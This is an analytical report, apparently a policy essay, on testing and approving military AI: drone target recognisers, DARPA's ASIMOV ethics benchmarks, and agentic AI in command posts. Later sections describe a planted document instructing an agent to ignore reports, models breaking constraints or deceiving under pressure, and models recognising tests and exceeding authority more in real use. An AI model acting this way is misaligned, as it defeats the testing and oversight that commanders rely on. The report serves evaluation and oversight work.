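Some disagreements will end when a court rules or a government adopts an official position, but those that come from different moral views may never end. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models for legal risk in military decisions, considers such benchmarks necessary before deployment but says they can't resolve debates about lawful action or moral responsibility. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that no benchmark can measure whether a system "is" ethical. It recommends talking about values instead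 of ethics, because this makes people specify whose values they mean. A programme office can easily follow that advice by reporting "agreement with a panel of ten British military lawyers" instead of "legal accuracy".

### When an opponent invents new situations

Directive 3000.09 requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. The usual proxy is the share of known countermeasures that the system withstands. If testers try 40 disguises on armoured vehicles, and the recogniser finds every vehicle under 38 of them but none under the other two, it misses 5% overall.

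A recogniser that is fooled by two of 40 equally tested disguises has a miss rate of 5%. That would be a fair forecast if the enemy picked disguises at random. Unlike fog, though, an enemy can adapt to the recogniser's weaknesses. An enemy who learns which two disguises work will put them on every vehicle, and the miss rate will rise to 100%. The enemy may also devise a disguise that was not tested. More trials with the same 40 disguises would not help with either problem, though they would in principle reveal a rare failure.

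An office can measure how hard a new trick is to find by recording how long outside red teams take to find one. It should also measure how long the programme takes to notice a successful trick and field a corrected model. If an enemy needs two weeks to find a disguise and the programme needs 13 weeks to respond, the recogniser will work as approved for only two weeks in every 15.

A real enemy has a stronger motive than a hired team and may be quicker. Better search tools will find more weaknesses before release, but no method can list everything an opponent may do. This criterion will therefore also always resist measurement, although the office can reduce the damage by planning for quick retests.

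### When the quality lies in an organisation's conduct

To judge governance, officials need to know, for instance, whether the programme office would ground the drones if a unit reported that the recogniser was marking ambulances as armoured vehicles. But the easiest things to count are completed reviews, signed forms and staff who have taken a course.

Browne and Bailey's indicators also cover whether the programme acted on a safety board's advice, but the results can still be ambiguous. Suppose two offices each complete 12 reviews. Reviewers at one office demand five changes, while reviewers at the other approve everything in 20 minutes. The first office looks better governed, but the second may have had a better design. If officials reward changes, reviewers can ask for trivial ones.

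Evaluators could learn more by injecting a fault into the organisation, as they would when testing any other safeguard. With a senior official's agreement, they could send the office a realistic report about a marked ambulance and measure how long it took for someone with authority to restrict the flights. The staff should not know the report is a test. Evaluators could repeat it at night, or a week before a major deadline.

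A checklist could just as easily overstate outside oversight by recording that Congress oversees the military's use of AI. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told reporters in 2026 that he didn't know in enough detail how the Pentagon uses AI to say whether a person always takes part in approving strikes. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that he also said he wasn't looking for that kind of detail.

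Much of the difficulty of assessing governance comes from present methods. An organisation's conduct leaves evidence that evaluators could study better than they do now. But they can't observe before release how the office will behave in a war, with new staff and a commander who badly wants to use the drones.

### When the quality lies in a person's understanding

Directive 3000.09 calls for weapon technologies that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A programme office might try to meet this by adding an explanation feature, such as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the recogniser's answer. It could ask operators to rate the explanations out of five. A rating of 4.5 would show that operators like the maps, but they might still not be able to tell when the recogniser is about to fail.

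Evaluators can test this by showing operators new pictures and asking them to predict whether the recogniser will find the vehicle. The choice of pictures matters because an operator who always predicts success, without understanding anything, will score 90% if the recogniser succeeds on 90 out of 100 pictures, but only 50% if it succeeds on 50. The office should run the test with and without the saliency maps to find out whether the maps help.

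Trust raises a similar problem because it should be warranted, meaning that operators rely on the recogniser where it is reliable and doubt it where it isn't. Suppose 95% of its boxes are right by day but only 60% at dusk. An operator who accepts 90% of the boxes at both times trusts it far too much at dusk. Acceptance rates for each condition would reveal this, but a questionnaire about trust in general wouldn't.

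Cadets at West Point have tried to assess commanders' understanding with software that presents scenarios involving lethal autonomous weapons and gives feedback on four aspects of moral agency: understanding, appreciation, choice and reasoning. Understanding here means knowing the weapon's capabilities and limitations, so the software can compare a commander's answers with facts. Moral reasoning is harder to score because the software's designers must first decide what good reasoning is.

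Most of the difficulty in measuring this group of criteria will probably ease as testers adopt better methods. A person's understanding affects their behaviour, which testers can observe. Testers will be less able to show how much an official must understand to be fairly held responsible, because that is another value judgement.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the 2023 revision kept it and that it has been central to the American position in UN talks on autonomous weapons. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover the surveillance drone, but it would cover the armed version.

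The phrase is hard to apply as a release criterion because whether a level is "appropriate" is a value judgement, and whether someone exercises judgement depends on what that person understands. The phrase also doesn't require a person to approve each attack. There is a practical case for this flexibility, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop incoming missiles, while a staff may have days to plan a strike on a bridge. A fixed minimum of five minutes' thought would be impossible for the crew and far too little for the staff.

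Critics see the vagueness as a weakness. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepts that the phrase recognises the value of human judgement but argues that the revision missed an opportunity to clear up ambiguities left over from 2012. The *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) from the advocacy group ARI objects that the phrase is undefined and that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

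The obvious numerical proxies for human control are the share of attacks that a person approved and the time spent on each. If an operator approves 60 targets in an hour, the average is at most a minute per target. Such a figure can show that the operator had too little time, but a longer time doesn't show that the operator used it well. The department's own figures focus on speed. Stanley (2026) told a House committee that AI had helped cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. This gain in speed doesn't show whether targeting decisions became better or worse. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

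The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, could replace some of the vagueness with requirements an inspector could check. It would make the department identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. For five years, commanders would also have to verify the system's targets with a second source, which Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes as non-AI.

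These records would be useful, but an office could satisfy the bill and still have poor judgement. For example, a second source adds little if both sources rely on the same outdated map. The bill also asks for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and oversight could be much weaker than approval of each target. Lawmakers have also proposed writing the directive itself into law. Tsotniashvili, an expert quoted by Oyer and O’Shaughnessy (2026) in *Small Wars Journal*, calls this necessary but insufficient. He warns that without ways to hold people accountable, it may preserve the appearance of human control while actual control weakens.

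### ASIMOV: measuring ethical difficulty

The directive also orders officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for the department's five ethical principles, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The most ambitious attempt at something similar is *ASIMOV* (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. It is meant to help developmental and operational testers measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it.

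DARPA gave contracts to seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales (DARPA, 2024). Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes a two-phase, 24-month programme. DARPA budgeted $5 million for it in 2024 and $22 million for 2025, according to The New Republic. At the start, the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

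#### A benchmark for a simulated drone

The most developed published result is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), from Kitware and its partners, with DARPA funding. *REBAR* breaks the five principles into smaller and smaller parts, down to events that a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a certain vehicle. Its example has 135 of these "observables". Software then generates many versions of a mission, and the drone passes or fails each observable.

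Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100. In the example for detecting vehicles, rain, fog, altitude and time of day are each rated. The difficulty is the lowest of the four ratings, so that a test with an easy condition can't earn a high score. Light rain rated 20 and fog rated 30, for instance, give a difficulty of 20. This rule avoids giving the drone too much credit for a success, but it can make a failure at a hard task look like a failure at an easy one. The thickest fog with no rain has a difficulty of only 10.

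The final score can also rise when the drone does worse. In a worked example, the drone passes three observables with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80, and its score is the lowest of these, 30. On a second run it fails the easiest one, and its score rises to 50, while a separate "confidence" figure, the share of observables passed, falls from 100% to about 67%. Diller and colleagues describe this openly, and it does no harm if officials read both figures. But an office that set a threshold for the score alone could reject the first run and accept the second.

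Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for military targets in 215 configurations. It recognised objects well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilians, even in the easier configurations. They conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. This result is a strong argument for their approach, because a mission success rate would have hidden the problem, but it comes from one system in one simulator. People also had to decide how close to a civilian is too close, and in the vehicle example "ethical difficulty" mostly means how hard it is to see. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes a great deal of expert labour and can't cover everything. For example, it can't test whether a physical kill switch works.

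#### A lawyer at the bottom of the scale

*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and other researchers at Lockheed Martin and two universities, uses a different scale. DARPA also funded this work. A 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means minimal legal compliance "as defined by a JAG lawyer", a military lawyer. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements on that baseline. Letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires, such as an A for deliberately reducing civilian harm.

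In one example, an armed drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment block to the north and a lone taxi to the south. The scene would be ethically difficult even in daylight and clear weather. The final number starts from a baseline based on a lawyer's opinion, and a different lawyer might set that baseline elsewhere, so the number is less objective than it may look. Arkin and colleagues describe proportionality as avoiding more force than the objective requires. Under the treaty, proportionality instead depends on how civilian harm compares with military advantage, so a system could do well by their definition and still carry out an unlawful attack.

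Both teams call their result an "ARL" (autonomy or autonomous readiness level), but their scales are incompatible. This conflicts with the programme's aim of giving testers a common language.

#### How the weights decide the result

Several ethical measures have to be combined before they can produce a ranking. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, studied this step at the University of New South Wales, with US defence funding. They assume that someone has already found acceptable measures of the ethical attributes, and ask how a simulation should weight them. In an invented example, an autonomous weapon receives these average scores in two scenarios:

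| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Scenario 2 | 8 | 10 |

One method sets the weights by how much each score varies in the simulation. It gives force protection 54% and proportionality 46%, and Scenario 1 ranks as the better place to use the weapon, by 9.94 to 8.92. Another method, which includes a human expert's expectations, changes the weights to 7% and 93%, and Scenario 2 ranks higher, by 9.86 to 4.77. The ranking reverses when the weight on force protection crosses about 46%, so the first result was close to reversing.

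Akay and colleagues take this as evidence that human judgement should be part of the process. But their second method gives the most weight to whichever attribute differs most from what the expert expected, regardless of how much the expert thinks it matters. If the expert had predicted the simulated pattern for proportionality exactly, its weight would have been zero. The method based on variation has a similar flaw. As they explain, casualties would receive little weight if they were high in every scenario, because they wouldn't help to tell the scenarios apart. That may be reasonable for choosing which simulations to run next, but a release decision should not treat casualties as unimportant because they are always high. Akay and colleagues do rely on a commander to approve the measures beforehand and make the final choice.

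#### Objections to the programme

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for the control of military robots, told The New Republic that ethics "isn't quantitative" and that people develop moral character by making poor decisions and learning from them. This is a good objection to calling a drone ethical, but a weaker one to counting how often it marks a target beside a civilian. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and visiting scholar at DARPA, defended the research, saying it would be useful to show more definitively whether machines can capture ethics.

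In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) raises an objection that would remain even if ASIMOV succeeded. She wants people to ask whether present conduct is leading to a more violent future, instead of asking what would make weapons legally compliant. A test team can't answer that question about a single drone, and a release decision is probably the wrong place to try.

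### What expert estimates can replace

Anything that matters can arguably be estimated. If good governance makes a difference, it must have observable effects, such as faster responses to faults. An imprecise estimate can still be useful, and a range of 5% to 20% is better than "some risk". Officials also make trade-offs whether or not they write them down. A commander who approves one strike and rejects another has implicitly weighed civilian lives against military advantage, and written numbers would at least let others check whether the weighing was consistent.

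This argument works well for uncertain facts. An office can't test how soon an enemy will find a way to fool the recogniser, but it can ask ten specialists separately for a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. If most expect it to take between two weeks and six months, the office has a good reason to schedule retests every few weeks. It can also compare the specialists' past predictions with what happened. If an analyst gave 50 predictions a probability of 80% and only 30 came true, the office should treat that analyst's next "80%" as closer to 60%.

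An expert's probability estimates can be checked only if later events show whether the expert was right. Many forecasts like "There is a 70% chance that the enemy will use nets this winter" can together show how well calibrated the expert is, but no later event would reveal whether a strike was "70% proportionate". The expert could instead estimate the probability that a panel of military lawyers would approve the strike. That forecast can be tested, but only against the panel's decision, and the panel could be wrong about proportionality.

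Specialists' estimates also shouldn't replace tests that the office could run. If specialists think the recogniser finds 95% of vehicles in snow, the office should test it on photographs of vehicles in snow. Where the standard is a value judgement, specialists can tell an official what is likely to happen to the family in the farmhouse, but the official must decide whether the strike is worth that risk.

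## AI agents: when test results stop applying

The drone's recogniser has one job, and a test team can check each box it draws against a label. A general-purpose language model can summarise a report, translate an intercepted message or draft an order, so its error rate depends heavily on which tasks the team chooses to test. A 2% error rate on summaries is weak evidence of how often the model will make mistakes when drafting orders. AI agents are harder still to test. An agent built on such a model looks up information, operates other software and stores notes for later as it works, and it may make a serious mistake halfway through a task that appears to end well.

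The Department of Defense's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward signal) and "other advanced types of AI". The exclusions are meant to last until test procedures for these systems mature. The first two probably apply to most current agents, which run on language models that developers trained partly by reinforcement learning. General rules on testing may still cover an agent, but the manual doesn't give programme offices a method for testing one.

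The department does not appear to have updated the manual. Its official list of manuals, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, runs to July 2026 and shows no change to the manual since its original date of 9 December 2024. The department issued a new manual on cyber testing in February 2026. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the office that oversees developmental testing, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

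On 25 June 2026 the Department of War announced "Agent Network", a project to use AI agents for battle management and targeting. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department says that the agents don't select or strike targets on their own and that commanders make every decision. It promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but the announcement gives no criteria. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes a defence intelligence security official from outside the project, who said that many offices are starting to use agents and that tracking how each agent performs is a major challenge.

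### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, which Ulysse Richard and five colleagues published in August 2026, examines what it would take to keep such a promise. They went through 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. A practice counted only if the document made clear what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. Richard and colleagues then asked what each method takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups:

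| Group | What ordinary tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Agents devise new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs when they design the test | Agents choose their own sources |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and agents can join after approval |
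| Stability | Repeated trials are independent results of a stable process | Each step depends on earlier ones, so small differences grow |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Agents set and reorder their own subgoals |
| Composability | Tests of the parts help to predict the whole | Agents exchange free text that nobody specified in advance |
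| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and intervene in time | Agents work fast, change over time and delegate to each other |

Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from how agents work and from what the test methods require, without testing any agents. They point out that classified programmes may have better methods, and that public documents leave out much of what experienced testers do informally. They interviewed a dozen specialists, but chose them through personal contacts. The study can therefore show where the documented reasons for trusting a test result are weak, but not how often agents fail in service.

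#### Specifiability

Nobody can test every input, so testers usually divide the inputs into classes and try a few from each. In one of Richard and colleagues' invented scenarios, an agent recommends how to assign units across a theatre of operations. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. Another, an hour before the main attack, reassigns the unit protecting it. Both belong to the class "reassign one unit", so a tester who samples one case from that class may try only the harmless one. Finer classes would help here, but the agent can combine units, times and places in ways that nobody thought to list.

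An agent's freedom to choose its sources also complicates comparisons. If it consults the radar more often in fog, a team that compares its performance in clear and foggy weather is partly comparing camera data with radar data. An enemy could also plant a document containing an instruction to disregard reports from a certain valley, and the agent might follow it. Checking the document's format wouldn't catch this.

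#### Stability

In another scenario, two military staffs give the same problem to the same planning agent and receive different plans, although neither staff has made a mistake. Both plans may be good, but a tester who has seen one knows little about the next, and the two staffs may end up preparing for different operations. A 2025 study by Atil and colleagues found that even a single answer from a language model can vary between runs under settings that users expect to give identical results.

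An agent's objective can also change, as with the command system that reorders priorities during an operation. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark in which many leading models broke their constraints or acted deceptively when the task pressured them to get a result. Newer generations of models were not reliably safer than older ones.

#### Composability

Engineers normally test the parts first, so that tests of the whole system can focus on how the parts interact. Suppose a planning agent delegates supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the supply plan assumes that the attack starts on Tuesday and the strike plan assumes Thursday. No test of a single agent could have found this conflict, because it is between two agents' plans. Here the agents have also replaced the conversations in which staff officers would have noticed it.

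In a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time when using either of two models alone, but 43% of the time when using them together. The experiment tested a deliberate attack on a pair of models, not a command system, so the 43% isn't an estimate for agents in a headquarters. But it shows that a low failure rate for each model doesn't guarantee a low rate for the two combined.

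Tests of a whole team of agents may produce results too noisy to interpret. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs of the same system. A programme office would learn almost nothing from comparing two such designs by running each once.

#### Supervisability

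In the last scenario, an agent proposes new tasks for units whenever their status changes, and an officer approves or rejects each proposal. If the agent makes 20 proposals an hour, the officer has three minutes for each. In heavy fighting it might make 120, which leaves 30 seconds for each when a mistake would do the most damage. As approval becomes routine, the agent in effect makes the decisions. Richard and colleagues recommend recording how often operators reject proposals and why. A low rejection rate alone is ambiguous, since it can mean that the proposals are good or that operators are approving them unread.

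They do not assess whether testers could restore this assumption. That would require experiments on human operators, which were not among the practices they reviewed. It would also require a stable measure of the agent's performance, because nobody can judge whether an officer trusts an agent too much without knowing how well the agent performs. This is a serious gap in the evidence for Agent Network, whose main stated safeguard is that commanders make every decision. The experiments with cadets and simulated drones don't fill this gap, because they tested how people respond to one label at a time, not to a stream of plans.

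### How small errors build up

Suppose an agent in a brigade headquarters plans a supply run in 20 steps, such as checking stocks, choosing a road and finding free lorries. If it has a 1% chance of getting each step wrong, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing the task without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Longer tasks are much less likely to succeed:

| Error rate per step | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
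|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 78% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

An error rate that is excellent for the drone's recogniser can therefore be poor for an agent. To complete 95% of its 20-step tasks without an error, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.26% per step.

Each step in a real task depends on the results of earlier ones. If the agent picks the wrong bridge in step 3, it will calculate the wrong distance, order the wrong amount of fuel and send the lorries at the wrong time. Suppose a team measures an error rate of 1% by testing each step separately with correct information, but in real use every step after the first error is also wrong. In complete runs of 20 steps, nearly 10% of all steps will be wrong. The agent will complete 82% of runs without an error, but the other 18% may contain long chains of mistakes.

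The simple calculation can also be too pessimistic when errors depend on one another. An out-of-date map might cause an error at every step in 1% of tasks and none in the other 99%. The average error rate per step is again 1%, but the agent completes 99% of its tasks correctly. The agent may also notice half its mistakes and correct them before going on, which would raise its success rate from 82% to about 90%.

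A team should therefore test whole tasks as well as individual steps. If an agent completes 59 tasks without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that it succeeds in at least 95% of such tasks. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but the steps within a task can depend on each other. The result applies only to tasks like those in the test, so 59 successful supply runs of 20 steps each do not show how reliably the agent would complete a week-long plan of 500 steps.

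An average success rate can hide an agent's unreliability on particular tasks. Suppose testers give an agent ten different tasks and run each one ten times, and 90 of the 100 runs succeed. The agent may have failed once on every task, or it may have completed nine tasks every time and never completed the tenth. In the second case, officials could approve the agent for the nine tasks and forbid the tenth, but they would need to see the results for each task to know that.

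### Memory and the age of evidence

Testers can link their evidence to a version number when software stays the same until someone changes it, but an agent with a lasting memory can change under the same version number. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of nearby shipping for a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the agent passes on its observations and its own conclusions without marking which is which. Suppose that on Monday the agent concludes from a vessel's slow speed that the vessel is a fishing boat. By Thursday it treats this as a fact and no longer checks it against sensor data. Nobody has altered the model or the software, so the configuration records still show the same system that passed the test.

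The Department of Defense's manual provides for changes after fielding. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger new tests, and master plans must include a plan for monitoring the system. Test agencies must also help to detect "data drift", a change in the inputs that a system receives, such as the first snow of winter for the drone. These rules are sensible, and an office could adopt them for an agent even though the manual excludes it. But the agent's behaviour can change even when its inputs look much the same, because it uses its notes to interpret them. Richard and colleagues find that methods for monitoring behaviour are less mature than methods for monitoring data.

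The simplest solution is to freeze or erase the memory, but then the agent can't carry its understanding of the situation from one watch to the next, which is a large part of its value. Another option is to keep a frozen copy of the system as approved, periodically give it a sample of real inputs, and compare its answers with those of the agent in service. Some disagreement is normal, even between two such copies. If two copies disagree on 40 of 500 inputs, and the agent in service disagrees with one of them on 90, the accumulated memory is probably responsible for most of the difference. The team still has to find out which answers are better, since the agent in service may have learned something useful.

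The frozen copy also helps compensate for a weakness in automatic monitoring. Some monitors compare an agent's behaviour this week with a continually updated baseline from recent weeks. They can detect a sudden change, but an agent that gets slightly worse every week may never trigger an alarm.

To find the cause of a change, testers can add, remove or alter individual notes and rerun the same task, using an agent without memory as a comparison. Correcting the fault can be harder than finding it. The conclusion about the fishing boat may already have gone into a daily summary, another agent's notes and a patrol plan, and deleting the original note does not remove it from them. Researchers have proposed ways to trace such copies, but these require a record of each note's origin from the moment the agent writes it. Richard and colleagues report that deployed systems rarely keep such records.

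When an agent is used infrequently, its early test results are more out of date by the time testing ends. The formula for failure-free tests requires 299 trials without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If a headquarters gives its agent ten tasks a week, collecting that many trials from real work takes about 30 weeks. By then, the agent has 30 more weeks of memory than it had in the first trials.

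### When a model recognises the test

A measured rate also applies in use only if the system behaves there as it did in the test. The drone's recogniser can respond differently to exercise and battlefield pictures only if the pictures themselves differ. A language model may detect signs that a scenario is artificial, such as invented place names or a too-convenient temptation to break a rule.

Some recent models have written during evaluations that they might be being tested. Evaluators then have less reason to assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use, although the remark doesn't show that the model behaves better because it suspects a test.

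The effect on a measured rate could be large. Suppose an agent exceeds its authority in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of the trials, the expected result is:

(0.95 × 0.1%) + (0.05 × 5%) ≈ 0.3%

If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real tasks, the rate in service will be:

(0.10 × 0.1%) + (0.90 × 5%) ≈ 4.5%

The true rate is about 13 times the measured one, and the agent would easily pass a 1% threshold. Running more trials of the same kind would make the team's estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

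The team could separately analyze the trials in which the model gave no sign of suspicion. In a test of 1,000 trials, that leaves about 50. Even if the agent never exceeded its authority in those 50, the upper bound on the rate at which it does so would be about 6% at 95% confidence. Those trials may also be unusual, and the model may sometimes suspect a test without any sign of it in the record.

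More realistic tests should help, such as scenarios built from recorded work with the original names, formats and irrelevant messages left in. Testers can also compare the test result with a sample of the agent's real tasks after release, though few of these will include a strong temptation to break a rule. Officials should ask for both before they rely on a low rate of misconduct. An agent that suspects it is being tested could also mistake a real operation for an exercise and treat its own actions as harmless.

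### Claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues think that the public evidence can't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in a command post", but that testing could support narrower claims if the methods mature. They set out ten of these narrower claims, covering every group except supervisability. The most useful concern the agent's role, the path it takes, the actions it can't take and how much its behaviour varies between runs.

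An office can start by approving an agent for a limited role, such as drafting supply plans for one brigade from four named databases. This is an operating envelope like the drone's. Developers of self-driving cars already list the roads, speeds and weather that a car can handle, then test the car in a sample of those conditions. Nobody can list the conditions of a war as neatly, though, and the enemy will try to create conditions that are not on the list.

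Testers can judge the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. A supply plan may look fine even though the agent used last month's stock figures or deleted a record while making it. Washington Technology quotes the founder of an AI company on a business whose agent wiped a live database, and a correct final answer wouldn't undo that kind of harm. Checking every step takes people a long time, so some teams use another language model as a judge. Such judges are useful for finding runs that need a closer look, but they are a poor basis for approval. Research cited by Richard and colleagues found that changing an agent's written reasoning, while leaving its actions the same, could raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

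For the most dangerous actions, engineers can put a separate program between the agent and its tools. For example, the agent could draft any message, but the program would block every message to a unit outside the brigade unless an officer had approved it. Testers can then check this rule without predicting everything the agent might try. The method works only for rules that engineers can state exactly, which excludes instructions such as "support the commander's intent".

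Finally, testers can run the same task many times with the same model, tools, settings and starting memory, and report how much the results vary. They also need to know this normal variation when they compare the agent with a frozen copy.

For teams of agents, Richard and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the messages between agents and recording how far each error spreads. They would also reopen the approval whenever someone adds an agent or rearranges the team, even if the new agent has passed its own tests. Many of these methods come from recent preprints or from civilian fields, and nobody has validated them in a command post. Richard and colleagues leave the pass marks to the official who decides whether to field the system. For example, they ask whether testers can measure how much an agent varies, but not how much variation is acceptable.

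### Approvals that expire

Some evidence about an agent can only come from real use, and all of it may go out of date. Richard and colleagues therefore describe the decision to field an agent as "a continuing act". They propose that when testers can't produce the evidence, the approval should expire under defined conditions and someone should be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. They organize the evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that links it to a claim about the system.

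For the supply-planning agent, an approval might lapse on the earliest of these events:

- 90 days have passed since the last full test.
- Someone has changed the model, added a tool or connected another agent.
- The agent in service disagrees with its frozen copy on more than 15% of a standard sample.
- The agent has attempted an action that the blocking program forbids.

The approval would also name an officer who receives the monitoring results and has the authority to renew or narrow the approval, or to withdraw the agent. Otherwise, the monitoring team may assume the programme office is watching the figures, while the programme office assumes the unit is.

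The figures in this example are arbitrary, and nobody yet knows how to choose better ones. Richard and colleagues say a primary unresolved issue is how much an agent's behaviour must change, and in what way, before someone should retest it, restore an earlier version or retire it. If the limit is too strict, normal variation will keep shutting the agent down and users will press for exemptions, but a limit that is too loose will leave the agent approved after its test results no longer apply. An office could start with a strict limit and relax it as it learns how much the agent normally varies.

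Not every change needs a full retest. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices agree in advance on a limited set of changes and how each will be checked. An army could, for example, allow a new map database after a short standard test but require a full test for a new model. Frequent model changes would still be a problem, because under the 30-day target in Hegseth's January memorandum, an agent that needs six weeks of testing might never have up-to-date results.

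Renewals also need staff. The Pentagon office chosen in 2022 to oversee the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Another office might handle renewals, but a department with hundreds of AI projects would still have to staff the work. If it doesn't, officers are likely to renew approvals without looking at the evidence.

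The approval also has to specify what happens if nobody acts by the deadline. If the agent keeps running, the expiry date is only a reminder. If it shuts down, a headquarters could lose its planning tool in the middle of a battle, and its staff may be out of practice at working without it. A reasonable compromise would be to limit the agent to a smaller role, such as finding and displaying stock figures, until the named officer has reviewed the results.

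## Approval by experts: how it works and how reliable it is

An expert gate is a point where named people must approve a system before it goes further, using their own judgement of the evidence. The officer who renews an agent's approval runs a small gate of this kind. The United States and Britain also have formal gates, whose approvers range from a programme manager to a government minister.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

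The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons, in addition to the department's ordinary approvals. Once someone has activated them, these weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, normally need no senior review.

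The armed drone could be semi-autonomous or autonomous. If the recogniser identifies a tank and the operator decides to fire at it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If an update lets the drone search a valley and fire by itself, it becomes autonomous. The directive includes a flow chart to help offices classify their weapons. This step matters because the reviewers may never see a weapon that its sponsors have misclassified.

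Some autonomous weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases by shooting at incoming missiles or other equipment, but not at people. The 2023 edition extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Kallenborn, an analyst interviewed by Breaking Defense, said the change had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

A weapon without an exemption has to pass the review twice:

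| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | The interface, training and procedures allow for it in practice |
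| Failures | The design makes them less likely or less harmful | The safeguards are in place |
| Testing | A plan for realistic tests, including enemy action | The results of those tests |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A full legal review |

A working group of officials from the offices concerned advises the approvers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that the weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and that training must help operators and commanders understand the limits of its autonomy. None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. The amount of testing must suit the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and the approvers decide whether it does.

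In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, which normally requires a decision by three officials. The deputy secretary cannot waive the legal review, and the ordinary rules on testing and safety still apply.

The procedure may be about to change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as aiming to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego objected to any revision that would shorten testing, reduce safeguards or limit human judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, and it is unclear from public sources whether the department has issued the update. A law passed in 2023 requires the department to tell Congress's defence committees about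 any change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

### Rating a hazard under MIL-STD-882E

The senior review covers only a few weapons. Many more systems go through risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882E, the department's standard for system safety, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. Engineers list the ways a system could cause an accident, rate each hazard and try to reduce it. Someone with the right authority must then accept the remaining risk before the system exposes people to it.

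The standard ranks the ways of reducing a hazard. Designing the hazard out is best, and training and written procedures come last. By that ranking, having an operator check the drone's sightings is one of the weaker mitigations.

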